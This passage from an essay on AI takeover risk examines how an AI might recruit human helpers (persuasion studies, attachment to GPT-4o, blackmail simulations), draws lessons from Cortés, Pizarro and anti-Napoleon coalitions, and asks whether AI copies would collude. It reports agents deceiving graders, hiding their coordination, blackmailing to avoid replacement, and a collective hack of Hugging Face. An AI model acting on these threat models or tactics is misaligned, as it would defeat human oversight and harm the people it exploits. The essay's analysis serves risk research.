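The rate of one in five is weak evidence of how these models would behave in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

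The maintainer stopped the attack through routine work, without a special plan against AI. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent that approached many projects would need only one careless maintainer, so keeping malicious code out of every project is a weakest-link task.

### Persuasion in conversation

An AI could also persuade people by argument, without using a false identity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

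In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants, professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All groups except the random one competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters later tried again after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

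| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement over control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

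The figure for the AI's lead over the coached debaters uses its results from the same experiment, while the figures for its other leads use its results from all three experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. No individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

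The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate information they received had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A misaligned AI might therefore lose little by including false claims.

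In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. An AI tried to persuade some of them to donate, and others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

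Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

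The study doesn't show that an AI can talk people into acting seriously against their own interests. Participants risked nothing by moving a slider, and the donors risked at most £1 of a bonus on a cause that few people object to. Someone who helped an AI escape might lose their job or their freedom, and would have to act against their conscience. Participants had also chosen to take part in a paid survey. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), and the people guarding an AI system would presumably know a lot about it.

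The study's findings are more worrying when an AI only needs someone to form a mistaken opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. An auditor who accepts a false explanation for a warning sign makes no sacrifice and doesn't feel disloyal.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

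*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user thanked OpenAI for bringing the model back and wrote, "We are a family." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent GPT-4o's users.

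Some researchers regard such attachment as a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that companies may keep such models running longer than is technically best, and that regulators may have limited time to act before attachment spreads. Users could oppose a model's retirement, and companies could delay it, even if the model had no plan to survive.

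The protesters' demands were mostly those of dissatisfied customers. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42 per cent called for access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5 per cent called for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through the release of the model's weights. An AI model classified the posts, and Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of its reliability, so the percentages are approximate.

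That small minority matters most for containment, because a company can't switch off a model that people run on their own machines. The demand was harmless enough for a chatbot that most people had stopped using, but users who made it for a dangerous system might also think they were saving a friend. Some people already considered GPT-4o unsafe. Wu cites a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

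But asking a company to keep a model is very different from helping the model against other people. The protesters used petitions and public posts, which are legitimate ways to influence a company. Someone who loves a chatbot might still refuse to steal its weights or hide it from the police.

The protest also had less effect the second time. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. They received two weeks' notice, and protest posts reached their highest number, but OpenAI went ahead. Users' attachment had delayed the shutdown by six months, a delay that could matter a great deal if a company had reason to shut a model down quickly.

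### Threats, rivalry and belief in succession

Some people argue that AI should eventually take humanity's place. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that humanity should not fear or resist being succeeded by AI.

Karnofsky replies to a milder version of this view, that an AI victory might be fine because AIs have rights too. He agrees that they may deserve rights and would welcome a compromise that respected those rights. But he expects AIs that defeated humanity to run the world according to whatever goals they had, which might not include beauty or preventing suffering. Someone who hopes for worthy successors therefore has a reason to oppose an AI whose goals are unknown or repugnant.

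People can also favour succession without being willing to bring it about by force or fraud. A philosopher may expect it to take centuries and to happen with general consent. Still, an AI looking for allies could easily find people who had published such views, and they would need less persuading. Employers could identify these people just as easily and keep them out of sensitive posts, though excluding them for their opinions would be unfair to most.

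People can use an AI against human rivals without liking it or wanting it to win. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters. Those users presumably think they control their systems. The danger increases if competition gives them a reason to ignore signs of misalignment. A government might do so if it believed an AI was its best defence against an enemy, and unlike most individual helpers, it could offer the AI land, electricity and soldiers.

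Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. These simulations don't measure how often real people would give in to such threats. A threat also turns its target into an enemy, who may go to the police if they trust the police to protect them. Blackmail works best on people who fear exposure more than they fear the AI, so an organization that treats confessions leniently would be harder to penetrate.

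### Turning one person who matters

A modest change in many people's attitudes is very useful to an AI that needs any willing helper, such as someone to rent a server, but much less useful to one that needs a particular person, such as the engineer who controls access to a data centre. Suppose that people's willingness to help an AI follows a normal distribution, and that only those more than four standard deviations above the current average would do so. That would be about 32 people in a million. If the AI raised everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation, the number would rise to about 233, but the chance that any particular engineer would help would still be only about 0.02 per cent.

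The figure of half a standard deviation is only an assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy, and willingness to betray an employer may be much harder to change. They also point out that platforms can restrict whom an AI can contact, and that few people outside a paid study would give it their attention for 14 minutes.

Approaching many people also increases the risk that someone will report the AI. Suppose that each person it approaches has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help and a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach. The AI has a one-in-six chance of finding one helper before someone reports it, and a 0.5 per cent chance of finding three. If the authorities act on only one report in ten, the AI's chance of finding one helper before they act rises to two in three, and its chance of finding three rises to about 30 per cent. Its chances therefore depend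 heavily on whether people share reports and take them seriously.

An AI can reduce the number of reports by disguising its approach as a job offer or a routine request, but the disguise limits what it can ask for. A courier may deliver a parcel without asking questions, while a security officer asked to disable an alarm will probably want to know why.

The people an AI tries to persuade can also hear from others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuader had the participant's attention and nobody argued back. An official, by contrast, has colleagues and may have another AI system to check claims. The study didn't test how well these other sources would offset the AI's influence. Warning people that a message comes from an AI may not be enough, since the researchers cite evidence that such labels don't make messages less persuasive.

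The AI that a person in a key post uses every day at work might have the best chance of winning her over. It could learn what she cares about, earn her trust with good advice and wait until she was angry with her employer. The persuasion experiments studied short conversations with strangers, and the research on GPT-4o studied public posts, so neither shows how often this would work. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

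Organizations can protect themselves by requiring two people to approve any dangerous action. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of getting each person to approve, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 0.01 per cent chance of getting both approvals. But if the two people rely on the same AI adviser, or if one trusts the other's judgement, the second approval adds little protection.

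## What past conquests and alliances show about divided opponents

An outsider can win over more than one engineer or official. Some conquerors have won over whole peoples and ended up ruling them. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of them as evidence about AI. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that commanded much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Each had only a small European force.

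Kokotajlo was answering the claim that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined before it could take over. The conquerors he describes had a tiny share of the world's resources. He thinks their technology and diplomatic skill were only somewhat better than their opponents'. They also knew little about the places they attacked and fought among themselves. He argues that their victories make a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes think. He suggests imagining humans at war with other humans who have AI advisers, and the advisers somehow becoming the real rulers. Kokotajlo isn't a historian and had done little research when he wrote the essay, but he later read three long histories and stood by his claims.

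### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés landed in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. On the coast, Cortés allied with the Totonacs, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. He then scuttled his ships so his men couldn't leave. According to HistoryNet, he marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 Totonac warriors and 200 porters.

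Cortés soon reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly 60 years. When his horsemen chased a small group of Tlaxcalans, a hidden army ambushed the Spaniards. In the battles that followed, the Spaniards lost about 50 men, and most of the rest were wounded. HistoryNet estimates that their porters could have carried enough ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. The anthropologist Ross Hassig writes in *Xicotencatl* that Cortés's defeat was inevitable by this point. But the Tlaxcalan rulers called off the war and allied with Cortés.

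In October the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that had recently gone over to the Aztecs. They then went on to Tenochtitlan, where the emperor Moctezuma let them in. According to Kokotajlo, they took him hostage and ruled the city through him. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend doubts they could have done this for months, since they had only one translator and depended on the city for food. She thinks they were Moctezuma's guests until April 1520, when a second Spanish force landed with orders to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. Cortés had a motive to claim he had taken control earlier. If Moctezuma had already submitted to the Spanish king, any later uprising would count as rebellion, and Spain could lawfully crush it.

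The second force had about 900 soldiers, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. That summer the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove the Spaniards out. At least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died in the retreat. Townsend puts the Spanish dead at 400 to 600, while Hassig counts more than 865 by the time the survivors reached safety.

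They fled to Tlaxcala, whose rulers renewed the alliance but demanded more in return, including lordship over three nearby cities. In the autumn, smallpox spread through central Mexico. The Tlaxcalans cut timber for thirteen ships to control the lake around Tenochtitlan, and a faction in the city of Texcoco joined the alliance. After a three-month siege, Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August 1521. The Spaniards later imposed their rule on their allies too, violating the treaties they had signed.

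### Who defeated the Aztecs

Kokotajlo says that about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies took part in the final assault. The Spanish figure is roughly right. In a passage Townsend quotes, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers at the end of April 1521. The number of allies is much less certain, because most figures come from Spaniards who wanted rewards from the crown and so had reason to embellish. Even with only 80,000 allies, the Spaniards would have made up about 1 per cent of the army.

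David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), stresses the part that tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators played in the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Historians have long attacked the legend that 500 men toppled that empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that small numbers of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires, and Publishers Weekly's review says he depicts the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives. Restall has proposed calling the conflict the Spanish-Aztec War, but Huber and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, object that this name leaves out the Tlaxcalans and other allies.

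Kokotajlo agrees with these historians that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, though they cast doubt on his explanation. He argues that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment probably couldn't have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards had superior strategic and diplomatic cunning, gained from earlier conquests. But the only first-hand accounts of the campaign are Spanish, and Hassig considers them self-serving.

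Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that the war was mainly a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards exploited. He thinks the Tlaxcalans were using the Spaniards in a war of their own. Cholula wasn't on the way to Tenochtitlan, and he suspects that the Tlaxcalans sent Cortés there to remove a hostile neighbour and test his loyalty. They had also seen that Spanish weapons could open gaps in an enemy's formation, which a large Tlaxcalan army could exploit far better than a few hundred Spaniards could.

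Townsend gives technology a larger role. She argues that it kept the allies loyal, because cities that resisted could expect Spanish horsemen to burn them. She thinks ships mattered even more than weapons. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came in early 1521. Many allies went home after a defeat during the siege, then returned after another ship brought powder and crossbows. This resupply contradicts Kokotajlo's claim that the conquerors won more or less without support from home. Townsend believes that if Cortés had failed, another expedition would soon have succeeded.

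Hassig and Townsend could both be right, since Hassig explains how one expedition survived and Townsend explains why Europeans eventually won. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed Cortés's 300 men alone. Keeping out later expeditions would have required many cities to cooperate for years, and even that might not have been enough.

### Why the Tlaxcalans joined him

The Tlaxcalans had strong reasons to want a new ally, because the Aztecs had surrounded them and were defeating their friends one by one. HistoryNet estimates that Tlaxcala may have been within two decades of total defeat. Townsend emphasizes the Tlaxcalans' fear of the Spaniards as a reason for the alliance. Cortés wrote that he burnt more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one with over 3,000 houses, and that the Tlaxcalans sought peace to save their homes and families.

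Tlaxcala was also divided, with two of its four provinces competing for dominance. Maxixcatl ruled one, and the family of Xicotencatl the Younger, who commanded the army, ruled the other. A victory over the Spaniards would have strengthened Xicotencatl, so Maxixcatl stood to gain from peace. When the council ordered a ceasefire, Xicotencatl refused to obey until Maxixcatl's troops withdrew and left him too weak to continue. In 1521 Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged, supposedly for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge and suspects that Cortés and a rival Tlaxcalan general wanted to get rid of Xicotencatl. This account is a reconstruction from thin evidence, but it shows how an outsider can benefit from a quarrel unrelated to him.

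Moctezuma tried to keep the Aztecs' subjects loyal by offering a year's relief from tribute to those who refused to join the Spaniards. But people in a city with Spanish horsemen outside it had a more urgent threat to worry about than tribute, and the offer was modest because the empire would still collect tribute once the year was over.

There was also no shared identity to appeal to. Townsend points out that the local language had no word for "Indian", and Hassig writes that people had Tlaxcalan or Aztec interests but no common Indian ones. People today have a word for humanity, but they may still see an AI as belonging to a particular company or country, and judge it by whether that company or country is a friend or a rival.

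The Tlaxcalans seem to have tried to find out what Cortés would do. Hassig suggests that they put the small group in his path to see whether he would attack it, and he did. If Cholula was another test, it showed that Cortés would fight the Aztecs' friends, but not how he would treat the Tlaxcalans once he no longer needed them. Better evidence existed in the Caribbean, where Spaniards had been subjugating islanders for a quarter of a century, but it hadn't reached Tlaxcala. Even Moctezuma, who had his coasts watched and asked wise men from across his empire who the strangers were, learned little. One man did warn him that the first explorers were only scouting a route and that others would follow.

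Joining the Spaniards may still have been a reasonable choice for the Tlaxcalans, who defeated their old enemy and later received some privileges. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, Spain rewarded its native allies with coats of arms, steel swords and, in rare cases, horses. But Tlaxcala also became subject to a distant king. University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes a painted document in which the Tlaxcalans cited their military service and asked the crown to exempt them from tribute. So a people can make a defensible decision for itself that helps an outsider dominate the whole region.

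### Peru, the Indian Ocean and Bengal

Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. Pizarro later had him killed, allied with Inca factions and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and rebelled, destroying four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he failed to retake the capital. It took the Spaniards until 1572 to subdue the region completely.

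Afonso usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and he too relied on local allies. His opponents had gunpowder, and some had more cannons than he did, but his ships were better. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso completed his plan to seize the key ports by 1513. That overstates his success, since his attack on Aden failed that year and the Portuguese did not gain control of the entrance to the Red Sea. He also wanted only to hold ports, which took far fewer people than governing empires would have.

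At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, one commander's defection was enough for Robert Clive of the British East India Company to defeat the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had about 3,000 troops, and Siraj ud-Daulah had perhaps 50,000. But Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept a large part of the army out of the fighting. Once in power, Mir Jafar made enormous payments to the Company and to Clive from the wealth of Bengal. The Company removed him three years later, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. An outsider can thus promise a bribe larger than it can afford, as long as victory will give it the means to pay.

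### Disease and selective examples

Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underestimated disease. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after further reading. He pointed out that plague hadn't helped Afonso, and argued that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger than the invaders. Barnett replied that a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, which would weaken it much more than the deaths alone.

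In Mexico, the timing partly supports Kokotajlo, because the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés about a year before the smallpox epidemic. The disease also struck both sides, killing the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma and Maxixcatl, Cortés's main supporter in Tlaxcala. In Peru, disease probably mattered more, since an epidemic seems to have killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

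Critics can also ask whether Kokotajlo picked unusual successes. He replies that it can't be a coincidence that three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that there were few failed attempts to set against their successes. But there were more failures than he allows. In 1517, Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition and fatally wounded its leader. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto spent three years marching through what is now the southeastern United States and died without conquering it. Cortés would probably have failed too if the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting him.

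In southern Chile, the Mapuche kept most of their land out of Spanish control for more than two centuries. They had no emperor to capture and no capital whose fall would end the war. This supports Buterin's view that many separate defenders can be harder to defeat than one central authority. The Aztec and Inca empires were vulnerable because each had a ruler worth capturing and many subjects who wanted him gone.

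### Coalitions that held together

Coalitions have also defeated conquerors, though often after several failures. Between 1792 and 1809, France survived five coalitions, partly because its enemies fought at different times or made peace separately. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805 while Napoleon crushed Austria, and he defeated Prussia a year later. In 1807 he allied with Tsar Alexander I of Russia.

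The Sixth Coalition formed after Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 and lost most of his army. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, and Austria followed in August. The allies agreed to avoid fighting Napoleon himself where they could and attack his marshals instead. Once they had worn down his forces, they combined their armies and beat him at Leipzig in October. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised 150,000 men and agreed not to make peace separately. Britain also paid large subsidies, which helped its poorer allies stay in the war.

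The coalition survived a serious quarrel. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France's restored king against Russia and Prussia. When Napoleon returned to power that spring, he found a copy and sent it to Tsar Alexander, hoping to split his enemies. Alexander stayed in the alliance anyway, and Napoleon lost at Waterloo in June.

Political scientists call attempts like Napoleon's wedge strategies. In "Preventing Enemy Coalitions" (2011), Timothy Crawford argues that the most effective ones use selective accommodation, in which a state makes concessions to some potential opponents to isolate the others. Defenders can use this method too. In the late 1930s, Britain tried to keep Italy from siding with Germany. Italy stayed out of the war when it began in September 1939 but joined Germany the following June.

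Crawford's example of an aggressor is Germany, which approached the Soviet Union in 1939. Britain and France were also negotiating with Moscow, but Germany could offer a share of Poland and control over other parts of eastern Europe, which they couldn't. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact in August, and Germany could then attack Poland without having to fight the Soviet Union. Less than two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union too.

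That invasion brought Britain and the Soviet Union together, and the United States joined them in December 1941. In January 1942, they and 23 other governments pledged not to make a separate peace. The main allies still kept secrets from one another, and Germany tried to exploit their distrust. In 1943 it announced that it had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers and accused the Soviet secret police of murdering them. The accusation was true, and it led to a break between Moscow and the Polish government in exile, but Britain and the United States stood by Stalin. In April 1945, Heinrich Himmler offered to surrender to the Western powers alone. They refused and informed Stalin.

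The coalitions that defeated Napoleon and Hitler faced enemies whose promises they could no longer trust. Russia had made a deal with Napoleon in 1807, and the Soviet Union had made one with Hitler in 1939, but both men later invaded. The coalitions also didn't need every country to join. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, stayed neutral in the Second World War, and Hitler still lost. Denying an AI any refuge would be a weakest-link task, so every country would have to take part.

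### How often states balance against a rising power

Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to prevent any one of them from dominating the others, by forming alliances or strengthening themselves. Much of the evidence comes from modern Europe, where the defeats of Napoleon and Hitler fit the theory well. "Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History" (2007), by William Wohlforth and eight co-authors, presents eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including ancient Assyria, Greece, Rome, India and China. It found no general tendency towards balance. One power often came to dominate, even when its neighbours had good reason to unite against it.

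During China's Warring States period, Qin's rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with separate deals and bribes to their officials. It conquered the last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE, ending the period. In the eastern Mediterranean, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help around 201 BCE against Macedon, which seemed the nearer threat. Rome defeated Macedon and eventually dominated all three. Rhodes and Pergamon had misjudged which power was the greater long-term danger, as the Tlaxcalans later did.

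Resistance sometimes worked even when it was far from unanimous. An alliance of only about thirty Greek cities defeated the Persian invasion of 480 BCE, even though many other cities submitted or stayed neutral.

Wohlforth and his co-authors attribute many failures to contain a dominant power to collective-action problems, uncertainty about who posed the main threat, and domestic obstacles to reform. Dominant powers often stopped expanding because they couldn't administer what they had conquered, or because new states entered the contest from outside. So when a power failed to take over, its neighbours' cooperation wasn't necessarily the reason. These cases are evidence against assuming that a serious enough threat would automatically produce a coalition, though they don't give a probability that people would unite against an AI.

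### How an AI would differ from a human conqueror

An AI might face fewer of the limits that stopped past empires. With enough computing power, it could run copies of itself to administer what it controlled, instead of relying on governors and garrisons as conquerors did. Cortés had to negotiate through an interpreter and learn local politics as he went, but an AI would already know its opponents' languages and history. It might also move much faster and leave people only one chance to unite against it, whereas Napoleon's enemies had more than twenty years to learn from failed coalitions.

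An AI's human allies could also fare worse than the Tlaxcalans who helped Cortés. The Spaniards needed living subjects to provide tribute and labour. An AI that could run its own factories and power stations might have no lasting use for people.

In other ways, an AI would be in a weaker position than the conquistadors. It would have no homeland beyond its opponents' reach to send reinforcements. At least at first, it would depend on chips, electricity and data centres that people operate, much as the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan depended on the city for food. When the people of Tenochtitlan stopped feeding the Spaniards, their horses had to eat straw floor mats. People could also cut off an AI's supplies, as long as nobody else supplied it instead.

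People also have sources of information that the Tlaxcalans lacked. Developers can test a system before releasing it, examine parts of its internal workings and share records of how similar systems have behaved. But an AI may behave well while it is weak and knows that people are testing it. Its record may also matter less to a government that sees a human enemy as the more immediate danger.

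## Whether the AIs themselves would act as one

Civilization's disunity matters most if its opponent is more united. Several companies train AI models and run each model as many separate copies, so a misaligned AI would be one of many, and the others might help it, fight it or ignore it. Comparing an AI with Cortés leaves this out, because it treats the AI as a single conqueror.

### How many AIs there could be

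In his post for Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates how large the crowd could be. He assumes that around 2036 a company trains one system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies for

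10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years in total. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware.

The number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to train the AI relative to running one copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, so changing only that figure to hers would reduce the number to about 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would increase the number, because training would also take far more computing power.

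Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, extrapolate from recent trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. Multiplied and rounded down, that is tenfold growth a year. After a decade at that rate, the world could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one it can run today. If investment stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI would still fall by a factor of about a million. But they add that more advanced AIs might each need much more computing power.

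Neither calculation shows whether the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky supposes that AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and then works out what would follow. He makes the same assumption in answering the balance-of-power objection, which is that nobody could bring down civilization if many companies and governments had AIs, because each would hold the others in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to side together against them. Three rival countries with 100 million AIs each may balance one another while the AIs obey, but if the AIs change sides together, all three countries face the same 300 million opponents.

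### Reasons to expect them to side together

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to react alike in the same situation. This could remove the fear of joining alone that holds states back in the stag hunt. If ten copies can predict that they will all choose alike, each can expect the others to join if it does, and each is better off if all join. Human governments have no comparable way to predict one another.

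AIs can also communicate quickly, and sometimes in ways that people don't notice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues in which AI agents hid their coordination in messages that looked ordinary.

AIs with different goals could still have a common interest in weakening human control, since people might retrain or shut down any of them. They wouldn't need to act on that interest early. Karnofsky compares them to people on the verge of revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. If he is right, seeing no plot is little evidence that one couldn't form.

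### Reasons to expect them to divide

Copies with the same dispositions can still want different things. If two copies each want to keep running but there is only enough hardware for one, they are rivals, like Collins's tennis players who each want to win. Copies also receive different instructions. A company may tell one to write a program and another to find faults in it, and each then gathers its own information. AIs from different developers also differ in their training.

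K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022) that many AI systems would not collude by default. Developers can give systems different training, knowledge and tasks, limit what they remember and whom they can contact, and have some check the work of others. A system considering a plot would then have to trust many unfamiliar systems, any of which might do better by exposing the plot.

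The argument depends heavily on the systems being different from one another. Suppose that a plot succeeds only if 100 systems all stay silent, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all stay silent is 37 per cent if they decide independently, but 99 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. Developers also have to build Drexler's safeguards, and a company may find it cheaper to use one model for everything.

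Rivalry among AIs could also make them attack too soon. Suppose a group of AIs has a 30 per cent chance of defeating humanity now and would have an 80 per cent chance in a year. Without rivals, it would wait. If another group has a probability *q* of taking over first, the first group's chance of winning by waiting falls to 0.8(1 − *q*), so attacking now gives it better odds if *q* is above about 0.63. Cortés similarly hurried to conquer Mexico before another Spaniard did.

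Humanity would be better off if rivalry between AIs cut an attack's chance of success from 80 to 30 per cent, and a failed attempt would warn people. But rivalry may also lead to more attempts. If three groups each tried in turn with an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 66 per cent. To lower that probability, people would have to learn from the first failure.

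### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning. It provides unusually detailed evidence of what a large group of AIs did when its members found one another.

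OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken into in the intended way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. One agent found that it could create folders there and choose their names. Seven hours later, on the evening of 8 July, after concluding that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Other agents answered in the same way. Within a few hours, more than 50 were using the store as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

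The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

That search led them to Hugging Face, where they looked for records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated files. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and that afternoon one of them gained the ability to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

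METR concludes that the attackers mainly wanted to understand the grader, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and each attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
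| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. The table fits this explanation better than a common plan to gain power. But some agents also helped others when doing so could ruin their own chances.

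### How far the agents acted as one

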